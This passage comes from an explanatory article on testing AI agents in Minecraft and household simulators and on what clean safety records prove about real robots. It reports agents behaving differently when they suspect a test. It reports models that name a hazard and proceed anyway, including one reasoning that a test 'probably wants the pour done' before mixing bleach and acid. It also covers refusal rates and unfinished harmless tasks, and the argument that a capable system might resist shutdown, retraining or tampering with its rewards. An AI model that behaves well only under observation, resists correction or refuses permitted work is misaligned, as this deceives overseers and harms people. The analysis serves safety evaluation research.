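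It is always possible to draw from two such distributions together so that the outcomes match with probability at least 1 − δ. If they match, the simulated and real runs still have the same history, and the same limit applies to the next step. The two runs therefore match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, so the distance between complete runs is at most

D_T ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T

With δ = 0.001 and T = 1,000 steps, the limit on the gap between simulated and real success rates is 63 percentage points, so a robot that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs might succeed in only 27% of real ones. Over 100 steps, the limit would be 9.5 points. Keeping it below 5 points would require a δ of about 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 steps, and about 1 in 470,000 for the 24,000 actions of a twenty-minute diamond hunt.

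These are worst cases, but a simple fault can produce one. If a real saw has a 0.1% chance of breaking permanently at each step, and the simulated saw never breaks, 63% of the real saws will have broken after 1,000 steps. If the real camera instead has a 0.1% chance of losing a frame at each step, the simulated and real runs differ by just as much, but a robot standing in front of a tree can wait for the next picture.

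The measure also ignores the size of an error. If the simulator always puts the saw exactly 10 centimetres from the trunk and the real saw always ends up a fraction of a millimetre off, the outcomes never match, so δ is 1 and the limit is useless, even though the robot may cut well.

Even this calculation requires both worlds to describe states and actions in the same terms, and Minecraft and a robot don't. Minecraft's state consists of blocks, items and creatures, while a robot's includes joint angles, motor currents and the strain on a saw blade, so a distance between probabilities over the two has no useful meaning. The actions don't match either, since one "attack" button in the game replaces a sequence of arm movements.

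Researchers can translate between Minecraft and the real world by describing both in the same limited terms, such as recording only whether the agent is within a metre of the tree. The value of δ then depends on the translation as well as the game. A coarse description can also omit details that affect what happens next. "Holding a log" could describe a robot with a firm grip or one holding the log by a twig and about to drop it. Minecraft doesn't model this difference, so an agent can't learn it there.

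### Finding the errors that matter

Two equally likely failures, such as a broken saw and a lost camera frame, can have very different consequences. In a May 2026 technical report, *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues look for the specific simulator errors that make an agent do worse outside the simulator.

The method starts with a recorded run in the "real" world and replays it many times, each time replacing the outcomes of some steps with what the simulator would have produced and measuring how the score changes. Each step gets a *Shapley value*, a game-theory measure of the average effect of replacing that step across the possible combinations of other replaced steps.

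A run of T steps has 2^T combinations, far too many to try, so the method splits the run into halves and tests each as a block. It drops a block if replacing it makes almost no difference, then splits the remaining blocks again. For a run of about 1,750 steps, this takes 11 rounds.

In one experiment, an agent playing the Atari game Pong scored 21, the highest possible score, in the ordinary game. It scored 15 when the screen went black at 15 random steps. Only two of the blackouts caused the drop. The first of these two came at step 536, but the agent didn't lose a point from it until about step 600, so someone looking only at the moments before the loss could easily have missed the cause.

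Another experiment changed CoinRun, a platform game, so that a coin sometimes took points away from the agent instead of adding them. The coin change didn't alter a single pixel, so comparing images wouldn't have revealed it. More realistic graphics therefore don't guarantee better transfer. A wood-cutting robot can't learn to free a jammed saw in a simulator where saws never jam, though it can probably tolerate leaves of the wrong colour.

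In all these experiments, the "real world" was a modified copy of the simulator. The method's guarantee also assumes that the harmful errors are few and that their effects don't cancel out. Those assumptions seem reasonable for a learned copy of Minecraft such as Dreamer 4's, which uses the same pictures and controls as the game. They seem much less reasonable for an agent that moves from Minecraft to a real garden, where every stroke of the saw is unlike anything in the game.

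### Three ways to narrow the gap

Robotics researchers commonly vary the simulator at random during training, fit it to measurements, or continue training on real data. They can also combine these methods.

*Domain randomisation* is the first of them. To prepare a robot for an unknown saw, researchers would:

1. List the settings they don't know exactly, such as the friction of the blade, the weight of the log and the position of the camera.
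2. Choose a range for each setting that probably includes the real value.
3. Draw new values at the start of every training episode, without telling the policy what they are.
4. Train a single policy π to do well on average, by maximising E_ξ[J(π, ξ)], where ξ stands for the settings and J is the expected total reward.

The policy isn't given the friction, so it has to cut in a way that works across the whole range or make a trial stroke and adjust. The range has to be wide enough to include the real saw's friction, but if it is too wide, the policy may become so cautious that it barely cuts.

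The second method, *system identification*, is to make the simulator match one particular robot. Researchers send the real robot a series of commands and record its response. They then send the same commands to the simulator and adjust its settings to minimise the total squared error:

Σ_t ‖o_t(real) − o_t(simulated, ξ)‖²

Researchers train the policy in the fitted simulator, test it on the robot, and refit the simulator using the new recordings. The fit is reliable only for the kinds of movement they measured. It also becomes less accurate as the blade gets blunt, and no choice of settings can make up for a process the simulator leaves out.

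The third is *fine-tuning*. Researchers put the trained policy on the robot, collect demonstrations or supervised attempts, and train the policy further on them. They usually penalise drifting too far from the starting policy, as in VPT's training. They then test the robot on logs it hasn't seen. Fine-tuning can correct errors that nobody knew the simulator had, but each attempt can damage the saw and takes real time, so one robot couldn't practise for 20 years, as VPT's agent did in game time.

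Researchers can randomise much of a block world, including its terrain, weather, textures and viewpoint, and can use a wrapper to blur the picture or delay the agent's key presses. On an open engine such as Luanti, they can also change gravity and digging times. But ordinary Minecraft and Luanti games don't model how firmly a hand grips or how far a branch bends, so researchers can't vary these. A researcher could write a script that jams a saw at random, but the agent would then learn to handle the scripted jams, which may differ from real ones.

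Fitting the game to real-world measurements works for the layout of a room, the height of a camera or the speed of walking, but not for cutting forces, because the game has no parameter for them. Fine-tuning takes place outside the game, so a block world doesn't prevent it, but the policy's key presses first have to be mapped to actions the robot can perform.

### From Minecraft to a robot car

*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Minecraft agent on a small wheeled robot. The agent received each goal as a picture taken from another position, with the target outlined. To reach the target, it had to work out how that viewpoint related to its own. The target was often out of sight, so the agent had to use landmarks that appeared in both views.

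Researchers started with ROCKET-2, an agent that had learned by imitating recorded Minecraft play. They generated about 100,000 tasks with random terrain, viewpoints, targets and starting distances, then trained the agent on them by trial and error. Its average success rate in Minecraft rose from 7% to 28%, and its success rate in archery rose from less than 1% to 28%. They trained STEVE-1, which takes instructions in words, the same way, but its success rate stayed near zero. They attribute this to language being poorly suited to describing where a distant or hidden object is.

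This was randomisation of places and viewpoints, with the game's physics left as it was. The researchers then put the agent on the car without any further training, using a hand-written translation of its actions:

| Action in Minecraft | Action of the car |
|---|---|
| Walk forward, back, left or right | Move 0.1 metres in that direction |
| Turn left or right | Turn the whole car with its wheels |
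| Look up or down | Tilt the camera |
| Attack | Sound a beeper |

The car had to approach a yellow ball indoors. In the easy version, it only had to turn right to see the ball, and both ROCKET-2 and the retrained agent succeeded reliably. In the hard version, a cardboard box hid the ball and the car had to drive around it. ROCKET-2 often just turned on the spot and succeeded in 3 of 12 trials. The retrained agent succeeded in 8 of 12. It found ways around both sides of the box, and in three trials it recovered after setting off in the wrong direction.

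With only twelve trials per agent, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two agents were equally good. Because ROCKET-2 had itself learned from Minecraft, the comparison suggests only that more practice in the game made the agent better at driving around a real box. To find out whether Minecraft is a good place to practise, the researchers would also have needed an agent trained elsewhere, such as in a simulator of real houses.

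ROCKET-2's vision network had learned from non-Minecraft images beforehand, and Cai and colleagues kept it fixed during training. They credit this network for the limited ability the agent already had to cope with new surroundings.

The car's failures match several rows of the table of differences. Its camera was much lower than a Minecraft character's eyes, so floor and blank wall filled much of the picture. It bumped into things and got stuck while turning. When the ball was more than 10 metres away in a white marble hallway, the car repeatedly drove a short way and then spun in a full circle. It did better in an office corridor with a textured grey carpet, though it still rarely drove straight. The researchers suspect that the bright, featureless hallway looked too unlike anything in training. Performance did not drop when the goal picture came from a phone, with different lighting and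 camera settings.

The trials hardly tested timing. The car acted about twice a second, compared with more than 15 times in the game, and stood still while a remote computer chose its next action. The ball didn't move either, so the car had the same advantage as an agent in a game that pauses between actions. The trials didn't test force, since the car only had to approach the ball, and the command for attacking in the game just made the car beep. Even the hard version matched an easy Minecraft task that an ideal player could finish in about 30 steps.

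The researchers also tested the agent in two other virtual worlds. In DeepMind Lab, a set of simple 3D mazes, it had to collect fruit. In a realistic environment made with Unreal Engine, it had to find an injured person and carry them to a stretcher. The extra training improved results in both, but the agent got stuck in dead ends in the mazes, and in the rescue task it collided with objects and couldn't open doors. Cai and colleagues say Minecraft lacks this last skill, but Minecraft has doors, which players open with the "use" button. The translation of Minecraft's controls for the rescue task left that button out, so the agent couldn't have opened a door whatever it had learned.

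### Real rooms rebuilt in the game

Researchers can also narrow the gap by making the game more like a real place. In *World2Minecraft*, a vision model uses photographs of a room to predict which small cells of space contain a wall, a sofa or another object. A program combines the predictions from different viewpoints, replaces each object with the closest match from a furniture library, and writes the commands that build the room in Minecraft.

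The automatic results weren't good enough to use directly. People had to remove floating fragments, fill holes and turn furniture the right way round, which took about 65 seconds per room, compared with about eight minutes to build a room by hand. This is a form of fitting to measurements, but it fits only the room's layout, so a robot still couldn't learn from it how hard to push a heavy door.

Zhang and colleagues used 15 of the rebuilt rooms to train language models to follow directions. A model saw the current view, read an instruction such as "go to the piano", and chose between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. For the larger of two models, training raised accuracy in these rooms from 38% to 80%. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, control a character, which walked to a piano. Both tests took place in Minecraft, so neither measured whether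 the skill carries over to real rooms.

The paper reports no test of these navigation models in the real rooms. An easy first test would be to ask the same questions about the original photographs of the rooms. If a model's accuracy fell from 80% to near 38%, most of what it had learned would be specific to the game.

The one result from outside the game concerns vision. Zhang and colleagues made a second dataset from 156 detailed Minecraft scenes, using add-ons with realistic lighting and more than 1,400 kinds of household object. They used it to help train a model that predicts the contents of a room from a photograph, then tested the model on NYUv2, a standard set of real indoor photographs. They measured *intersection over union*, which is the volume that the prediction and the correct answer share, divided by the volume that at least one of them covers.

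| Training data | Occupied space | Average over object types |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 49.91% | 29.70% |
| Real pictures and Minecraft | 50.34% | 29.91% |

The gains are tiny given that the researchers added about 6,100 game pictures and the whole real dataset has only 1,449. Seven object types improved and four got worse, with tables up by 2 points and televisions down by 3. Since the researchers give only one result for each condition, the overall difference could be due to chance in training. At best, realistic Minecraft pictures helped slightly when added to photographs. The experiment didn't test whether they could replace photographs.

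### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent provides stronger evidence of transfer, but between virtual worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the agent as a version of the company's Gemini model that sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It learned from people playing games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and then by trial and error. The researchers kept Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of this training to test the agent in games it had never played.

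The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from *MineDojo*, each with 15 starting worlds. SIMA 1, the previous version, could do only two of them, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 managed 26, including collecting coal and fighting zombies, and its success rates in both new games were more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. The count of 26 may overstate SIMA 2's ability. If one success in 15 attempts is enough to count, an agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 54% chance of getting credit for it.

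People who had played video games, but never Minecraft or ASKA, succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on a selection of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team say SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these beginners, but they warn against a close comparison. People often ran out of time, while the agent more often searched in the wrong places.

Minecraft wasn't entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned about the game from text and pictures. But this knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. Without training on game controls, two Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments. SIMA 2 seems to have combined what Gemini knew about the world with control skills from other games. ASKA is a better test of whether those control skills carry over, since it only came out in June 2024 and far less had been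 written about it.

Moving an agent between games that use the same screen, keyboard and mouse avoids the hardest part of moving it to a robot, which is translating its actions. SIMA 2 needed no such translation because pressing W makes a character walk forward in nearly all of these games. Most of the keys have no equivalent on a robot arm.

The SIMA Team also placed SIMA 2 in realistic-looking streets and landscapes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces an interactive world from a description. The agent could walk to places the researchers named, which suggests that it can handle a large change in appearance, but they give only examples and no success rate. The agent still used keyboard and mouse controls, and a generated street can't test how much force a robot needs to open a gate. The team call this a proof of concept and describe control of real robots as a future possibility.

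SIMA 2 could also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. In ASKA, Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on those scored attempts. It eventually scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set that included gathering berries and putting out a campfire. In principle, a robot could learn from video scores in the same way, but it couldn't always start again after a failure as the agent can in ASKA, because a failed attempt to put out a real fire may cause lasting damage.

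### PLAICraft's claim about real settings

In *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim for Minecraft, writing that its "rich, open-ended dynamics make learned behaviours transferable to real-world scenarios." They recorded more than 10,000 hours of play by over 10,000 people who shared a world and talked to each other. The recordings include the screen, the game's sound, the player's voice and every use of the mouse and keyboard, aligned to the millisecond.

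The claim that skills learned in block worlds carry over to the real world is an assumption, given as a reason for choosing Minecraft. The tests for agents take place in the game. A spoken question might be "What do you have in your right hand?", and the correct answer "Carrot". An agent could answer every such question correctly and still not know what to do with a real carrot. The experiment with the robot car supports only a narrower claim, that practice at relating different viewpoints can help over short distances.

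Some of what He and colleagues recorded may carry over more easily than digging or climbing. Knowing when to answer somebody, or which object they mean by "that one", doesn't depend on the world being made of blocks. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a voice-controlled robot, one with the Minecraft recordings and one without, and asking people to work with both in a real kitchen. If the first copy understood more requests or interrupted less often, it would have learned something from the recordings that is useful outside the game.

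## What safe behaviour in a simulated world proves

Suppose the wood agent runs 300 errands in Minecraft and never damages anybody's cabin. A developer who then gives it a robot body and sends it into people's gardens is relying on four assumptions:

- 300 runs are enough to reveal any failure rate that would matter.
- The agent behaves the same way whether or not it takes a situation to be real.
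- The game contains the situations and the kinds of harm that the robot will meet.
- Conduct that is acceptable in the game is acceptable outside it, and vice versa.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says that safety benchmarks rest on a "silent assumption" that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. A clean test record looks the same whether or not this assumption is true, so developers have to check each part of it separately.

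### How much a clean record shows

If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a higher failure rate than this would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

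| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The rule comes from medicine, and the statistician Hanley published it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn it so that they don't assume an operation is safe because nobody has yet been harmed by it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false positives among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% rather than an error rate of zero. Researchers who accept 90% confidence need fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean episodes then bring the limit down to 5%.

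Whether a limit is low enough depends on how often people will use the agent. At 1,000 errands a day, a failure rate of 1% means ten damaged cabins a day. To show that the rate is below one cabin a year, researchers would need about 1.1 million runs without damage. At 20 minutes each, these would take 42 years one after another, or about a month with 500 copies of the game running at once, so researchers can solve this part of the problem with more computers.

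The upper limit is also a poor guess at the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be cautious can backfire. Suppose an old agent damages the cabin in 10% of runs and a new one has 20 clean runs. A developer who compares the old agent's 10% with the new agent's upper limit of 13.9% will keep the old agent. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the new agent's expected rate is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Another common neutral starting point gives 2.4%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever is already known, which here might include the records of earlier versions.

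The formula also needs independent runs, and 300 runs from one saved world are not independent. If the cabin stands behind a hill in that world, the agent may never see it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, gives the usual correction. If researchers run the agent m times on each map, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same map, then n runs are worth roughly

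n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs on each of 30 maps and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 158, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and it rises to 9.5%. For the same reason, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) says that readers can't treat repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. It adds that a developer's "0%" can't be assumed to mean exactly zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding.

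Even a correctly calculated limit on the failure rate holds only for situations like those in the test. Suppose an agent always takes the nearest wood, and a cabin is nearer than the forest on one test map in 1,000. The agent has a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs on random maps. If a fence is the nearest wood in 80% of real gardens, the agent will damage the fence in 80% of them. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the two sets of situations. One such link could be evidence that no situation is more than five times as common in gardens as on the test maps. The failure rate in gardens would then be at most five times the rate on the test maps, provided the agent acts the same way in both. In the fence example, the failure rate is 800 times as high in gardens as on the test maps.

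A developer may also want to know how likely the next run is to produce a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates upper limits on this probability. A standard estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 300 runs produced four such kinds, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next run is 4/300, or 1.3%. The paper's limits could be checked because its samples came from 4,961 recorded sessions in which every failure was known. Developers have no complete list of failures for the real world, so they can't check the limits there in the same way.

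### An agent that behaves well only in tests

Now suppose an agent does harm in 20% of the runs that it takes for real and in none of those that it takes for simulated. If it takes 5% of test runs for real, its failure rate in the test is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1%. Researchers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If they stop after 50, they have a 61% chance of seeing none, and would then report an upper limit of about 6%. In use, if the agent takes every errand for real, it does harm in 20% of them.

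The statistics in this example are correct, but they describe the wrong mixture of runs. Only about 15 of the 300 test runs show how the agent acts when it thinks the situation is real. If researchers could pick out those 15 and all were clean, the upper limit from them would be 18%.

An agent that recognises a simulation can also behave worse in a test than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it thinks simulated actions have no consequences. An agent that did harm in 20% of the runs it believed were simulated, and in none it believed were real, would do harm in 19% of the runs in the same test. It would still be dangerous whenever it mistook a real garden for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

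The effect measured so far in robot tests is weaker than in these examples. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models as controllers of a robot in household and laboratory scenes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Even if it had suspected a test half the time, and suspicion had caused the whole difference, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would have been about 32% instead of 39%. Suspicion may not be the cause, because some scenes may both look more like tests and make the danger more obvious. In one episode, the model suspected a test but still poured bleach into acid, reasoning that the test "probably wants the pour done".

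An agent that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements, which compare safety tests with ordinary use by how often the model says it is being tested. Measuring how well a model spots tests is not enough either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared different measures of awareness and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

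A better approach is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recreated the conditions in which people use GPT-5.2. Three measures of how often the model recognised a test came within 2.6 times their rates in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's own use of a coding assistant. An odd task that makes the model suspicious in this kind of test should also make it suspicious in real use, so the test is still representative.

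Researchers could do the same for an agent that helps on Minecraft servers, since it would be tested and used in the same game, but they can't for a garden robot. A language model that can recognize Minecraft is unlikely to mistake a meadow of cubes for a real one, so even an assumption that it mistakes 5% of block-world runs for reality is probably too high.

### Harms that a block world leaves out

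Some harms can't occur in Minecraft at all, or occur only in a form that costs nobody very much:

| Harm | Nearest equivalent in Minecraft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A character loses health or dies | Pain, disability, and death without a restart |
| Loss of money | A player loses emeralds, which villagers accept in trade | Debts, rent, an owner who can't afford a new fence |
| Breaking the law | A server bans a player | Consent, liability, courts |
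| Permanent loss | A building is gone | Operators can restore a backup, but nobody can restore a 200-year-old oak |

More runs can't show whether an agent would avoid a harm that the simulated world leaves out. If nothing in the game can crush a person, an agent that fells trees carelessly will crush no one, even in a million runs.

Researchers can add substitutes, such as a script that takes points from the agent for trespassing. Such a script is still a rule written into the game, like the boundary in the diamond-filling experiment. The agent might obey it to avoid losing points, without knowing why trespassing is wrong.

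One loss in the game is real, which is the loss of a player's work. If an agent tears down a castle that took a player 40 hours to build and there is no backup, the player has lost those hours. Tests with human players can therefore measure whether an agent respects other people's work, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe around people.

### Simulated kitchens and laboratories

Household simulators cover some of the missing harms. Three recent sets of tests use AI2-THOR, which simulates furnished rooms where an agent can open a fridge, switch on a stove or break a vase.

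*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agent designs, all running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 750 tasks. Of these, 450 are hazardous and 300 are safe tasks for comparison. When the instructions spelled out a dangerous task step by step, the most cautious design refused 10% of the time, and six designs almost never refused.

Some designs still caused little harm, mostly because they were bad at the work. An agent called CoELA refused nothing but achieved the dangerous goal in only 16% of tasks. To separate inability from caution, Yin and colleagues compared each agent's success on hazardous tasks with its success on safe tasks of similar length:

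success on hazardous tasks = θ(1 − α)

Here θ is the agent's success rate on the safe tasks that it accepts, and α is the probability that it notices the danger and holds back. If an agent completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of hazardous ones, α is 25%. In 15% of the hazardous tasks it could have succeeded but held back, and in 40% it couldn't do the job. In every design, inability prevented more harm than caution did. An equally cautious agent that planned better would therefore be more dangerous. The calculation assumes that the safe and hazardous tasks are equally hard.

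Agents also refused more often when the instruction named the harm. A design called ReAct refused 48% of the vaguest requests, such as "causing harm to property", but only 19% of the most specific, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on. Real owners seldom name the harm, so refusals of openly harmful orders are weak evidence of how an agent will handle ordinary errands.

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, gave five models 1,350 hazardous tasks in 45 scenes. The models refused to plan harm to people much more often than damage to the room or to the robot:

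| Model | Refused harm to people | Refused harm to surroundings | Refused harm to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 90% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 12% | 22% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 2% | 4% |

These models are old, but the pattern matters for block worlds because property damage is the easiest harm to test there, and how a model treats buildings may not reliably predict how it treats people.

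The same experiment shows how a simulator can make an agent look safe. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a complete plan for 63% of the instructions to harm people, but only one in 450 (0.2%) ended in a successful action, so counting only completed harm would have made the agent look almost perfectly safe. For harmless instructions the figures were 72% and 70%, so the model could usually carry out its plans. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sound plan can fail because the simulator doesn't support an action or an object's state. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap in AI2-THOR, which has no "wet" state, so a program that checks the room can't detect whether an agent has poured water over something. They therefore had GPT-4 judge the plans as well.

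In both of those tests, many of the instructions ask the agent to do harm. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the hazard in the room. An agent might have to wash a butter knife in a sink where somebody has left a phone, and it should take the phone out first. The six kinds of hazard are misused appliances, things to trip over, fire, damage to property, spoiled food and dirt. Eleven models had to name the hazards in one test and deal with them in another.

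The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named 92.5% of the hazards and dealt with 60.1% when it had a written description of the scene, though the researchers tested it on only 100 examples. From pictures alone, it named 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. Qwen 3 VL 32B, an open-weight model, named 57.2% with the description and dealt with 19.7%. It chose the expected next action in 80.7% of moments without a hazard, so poor planning in general doesn't explain the gap. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues think models put finishing the task ahead of removing the danger.

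A second copy of the model that only looked for hazards helped with some of them. Qwen 3 VL 32B's success rose from 0.7% to 71.1% with misused appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% with fires. The models saw recorded runs instead of moving through the kitchen themselves. They received the correct list of earlier actions and had to predict the next one. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues expect worse results when an agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

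Alt's experiment comes closer to a robot's work and uses newer models. It has eleven tasks, such as clearing a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six models did each task in six settings, from chatting about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated arm. The information that revealed the danger was available in every setting. The models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes in the chat and 47% with the arm.

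The increase in unsafe behaviour varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% in chat to 80% with a simulated arm, and Kimi K3 went from 12% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. Good conduct can therefore carry over from one setting to another, but a developer can't tell from the first setting whether it will. A block world and a real garden differ more than chat and a simulated arm do. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the danger and then went ahead anyway.

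GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the best safety record. They didn't give way in any of the 1,131 episodes in which an operator pressed them to reverse a refusal. If those episodes were independent, the upper limit on their rate of giving way would be 0.3%. But the episodes came from only eleven tasks, and if all the episodes of a task always turned out alike, the limit would be 24%. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between. Safety tests also need harmless tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise appear perfectly safe. When they controlled the arm, the two models left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

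These simulators add hazards that matter in real homes, and they test whether a model applies what it has learned about bleach or fire to what its robot is doing. Their results are therefore better evidence about a household robot than an agent's sparing a cabin in Minecraft. The simulators still leave out most of the physics of an accident, such as how glass shatters or liquid splashes, and nobody gets hurt when an agent makes a mistake. Alt says the experiments still have to be repeated on a physical robot.

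### When wrecking a house is part of the game

*Griefing* is players' word for deliberately spoiling the game for others, such as by tearing down what they have built. Many servers ban players for it, but on others raids are part of the fun and everybody who joins accepts the risk. Language models are trained on text about both kinds of server, and that text makes clear that Minecraft is a game. An agent that wrecks a house there may therefore be playing a role that it would never take on in a real street, in which case the damage would be weak evidence of how it would behave when controlling a garden robot.

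The usual reply is that developers sell these systems as assistants. A player who asks an assistant for wood hasn't asked for a raid, and chopping down that player's tree house isn't an acceptable joke under any common set of rules. A company could argue that its agent makes the game more fun by being a nuisance, but players would judge whether it does.

An agent that destroys a house in the game gives convincing evidence about how it might act in the real world if the house belongs to the person it is working for. The evidence is weaker if the house belongs to a stranger or a rival team, because even a loyal assistant might then regard a raid as part of the job. Good behaviour may also depend on the game. An agent may spare every house only because it has read that griefers, players who wreck what others build, get banned, and that reason wouldn't apply if it were working in a real garden.

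Researchers can find out how much a game's rules affect an agent's behaviour by changing them. They could send the same agent for wood on a server whose rules protect buildings, on one where players have agreed to raids, and on one with no rule on the matter. If it damages houses in 1% of runs on the first server and 40% on the second, it is following the players' agreement, and its behaviour on the third shows whether it treats damage as allowed when no rule covers it. If it damages houses in 20% of runs on all three, the "only a game" defence fails, because the agent did the same damage where the players had ruled it out.

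### When a failure counts for more than a success

In the proposed tree-house experiment, a failure would be more informative about the agent than a success, because language models have been trained on so much text about Minecraft. The same may be true of other safety tests in the game, since an agent that passes may also have recognised the test or had no reason to do harm.

Bayes' rule shows how much a safety test in a simulated world should change a developer's estimate that an agent is unsafe to release. Let a be the probability that a safe agent fails the test, and b the probability that an unsafe one fails it. A failure multiplies the odds that the agent is unsafe by b/a, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). Suppose a is 1%, b is 30%, and the developer starts with even odds. The probability that the agent is unsafe then rises from 50% to 97% after a failure, but falls only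 to 41% after a pass.

A clumsy interface changes the result. Suppose that in 20% of tests, whether the agent is safe or unsafe, a mining command sends the character through a house the agent never saw. A safe agent now fails about 21% of the time and an unsafe one 44%. A failure raises the probability that the agent is unsafe only to 68%, while a pass still leaves it at 41%. The bad interface makes a failure much weaker evidence that the agent is unsafe, without making a pass more informative. Before blaming the agent, researchers should therefore repeat a failed run with an interface that shows it the house. Household simulators need the same check, since Yin and colleagues report that unstable physics sometimes makes objects collide even when the plan is sound.

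A clean record can also be worth more than a single failure. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other, in a test with 520 independent trials:

| Rates compared | Effect of no failures | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1 | Favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1 |

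In the first row, researchers would expect five failures at the higher rate, so seeing only one is reassuring. In the second, they would probably see none at either rate, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The asymmetry therefore holds for rare harms, which include the most serious ones. For common, minor damage, success in a large enough test is strong evidence of safety, though only in situations like those tested. A failure that researchers can reproduce also proves that the agent is capable of the harm, and a clean record cannot disprove that capability.

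Researchers can learn more from a pass by building a test that unsafe agents are likely to fail. They might put the cabin next to the starting point, hide the forest behind a hill and give the agent little time. If 90% of unsafe agents fail such a test and only 10% of safe ones do, Kaur calculates that one pass is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 straight passes on a test that an unsafe agent fails once in 1,000 trials and a safe one once in 2,000. To check that the test catches unsafe agents, researchers need an agent they know is unsafe. They could use one trained on EleutherAI's wood reward, since that reward ignores who owns the logs, as long as the agent can choose when to dig. The check may still overstate how often the test would catch a more capable agent, which might recognise the trap.

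### No second attempt

If a robot saws through the wrong fence, its makers can pay for the fence and correct the fault. Some AI safety researchers argue that the makers of a sufficiently capable system won't be able to do the same, because it could stop people from switching it off or retraining it. On this view, the first real test of the system would come when it first had the chance to do this in the real world, and if it failed, nobody could use what they had learned to correct it.

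Simulated tests can't fully prepare for real-world use, because an agent's situation changes when it leaves the simulation. In Minecraft, the agent's own program isn't part of the world, so a character can't dig its way to the computer that runs it or change the record of its rewards. An agent acting in the real world may be able to reach the computers it runs on. It might discover options that it never had in the game, and training in the game couldn't have taught it to leave them alone. Some behaviour may also appear only in larger models than those that researchers tested.

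Supporters of simulated testing reply that repeated simulation is still the best rehearsal available. Researchers can let hundreds of disasters happen in a game without real harm, and they can learn from each one. Not all supporters propose moving a finished agent from the game into the world. One option for the simbox is to raise a new agent of the design that did best.

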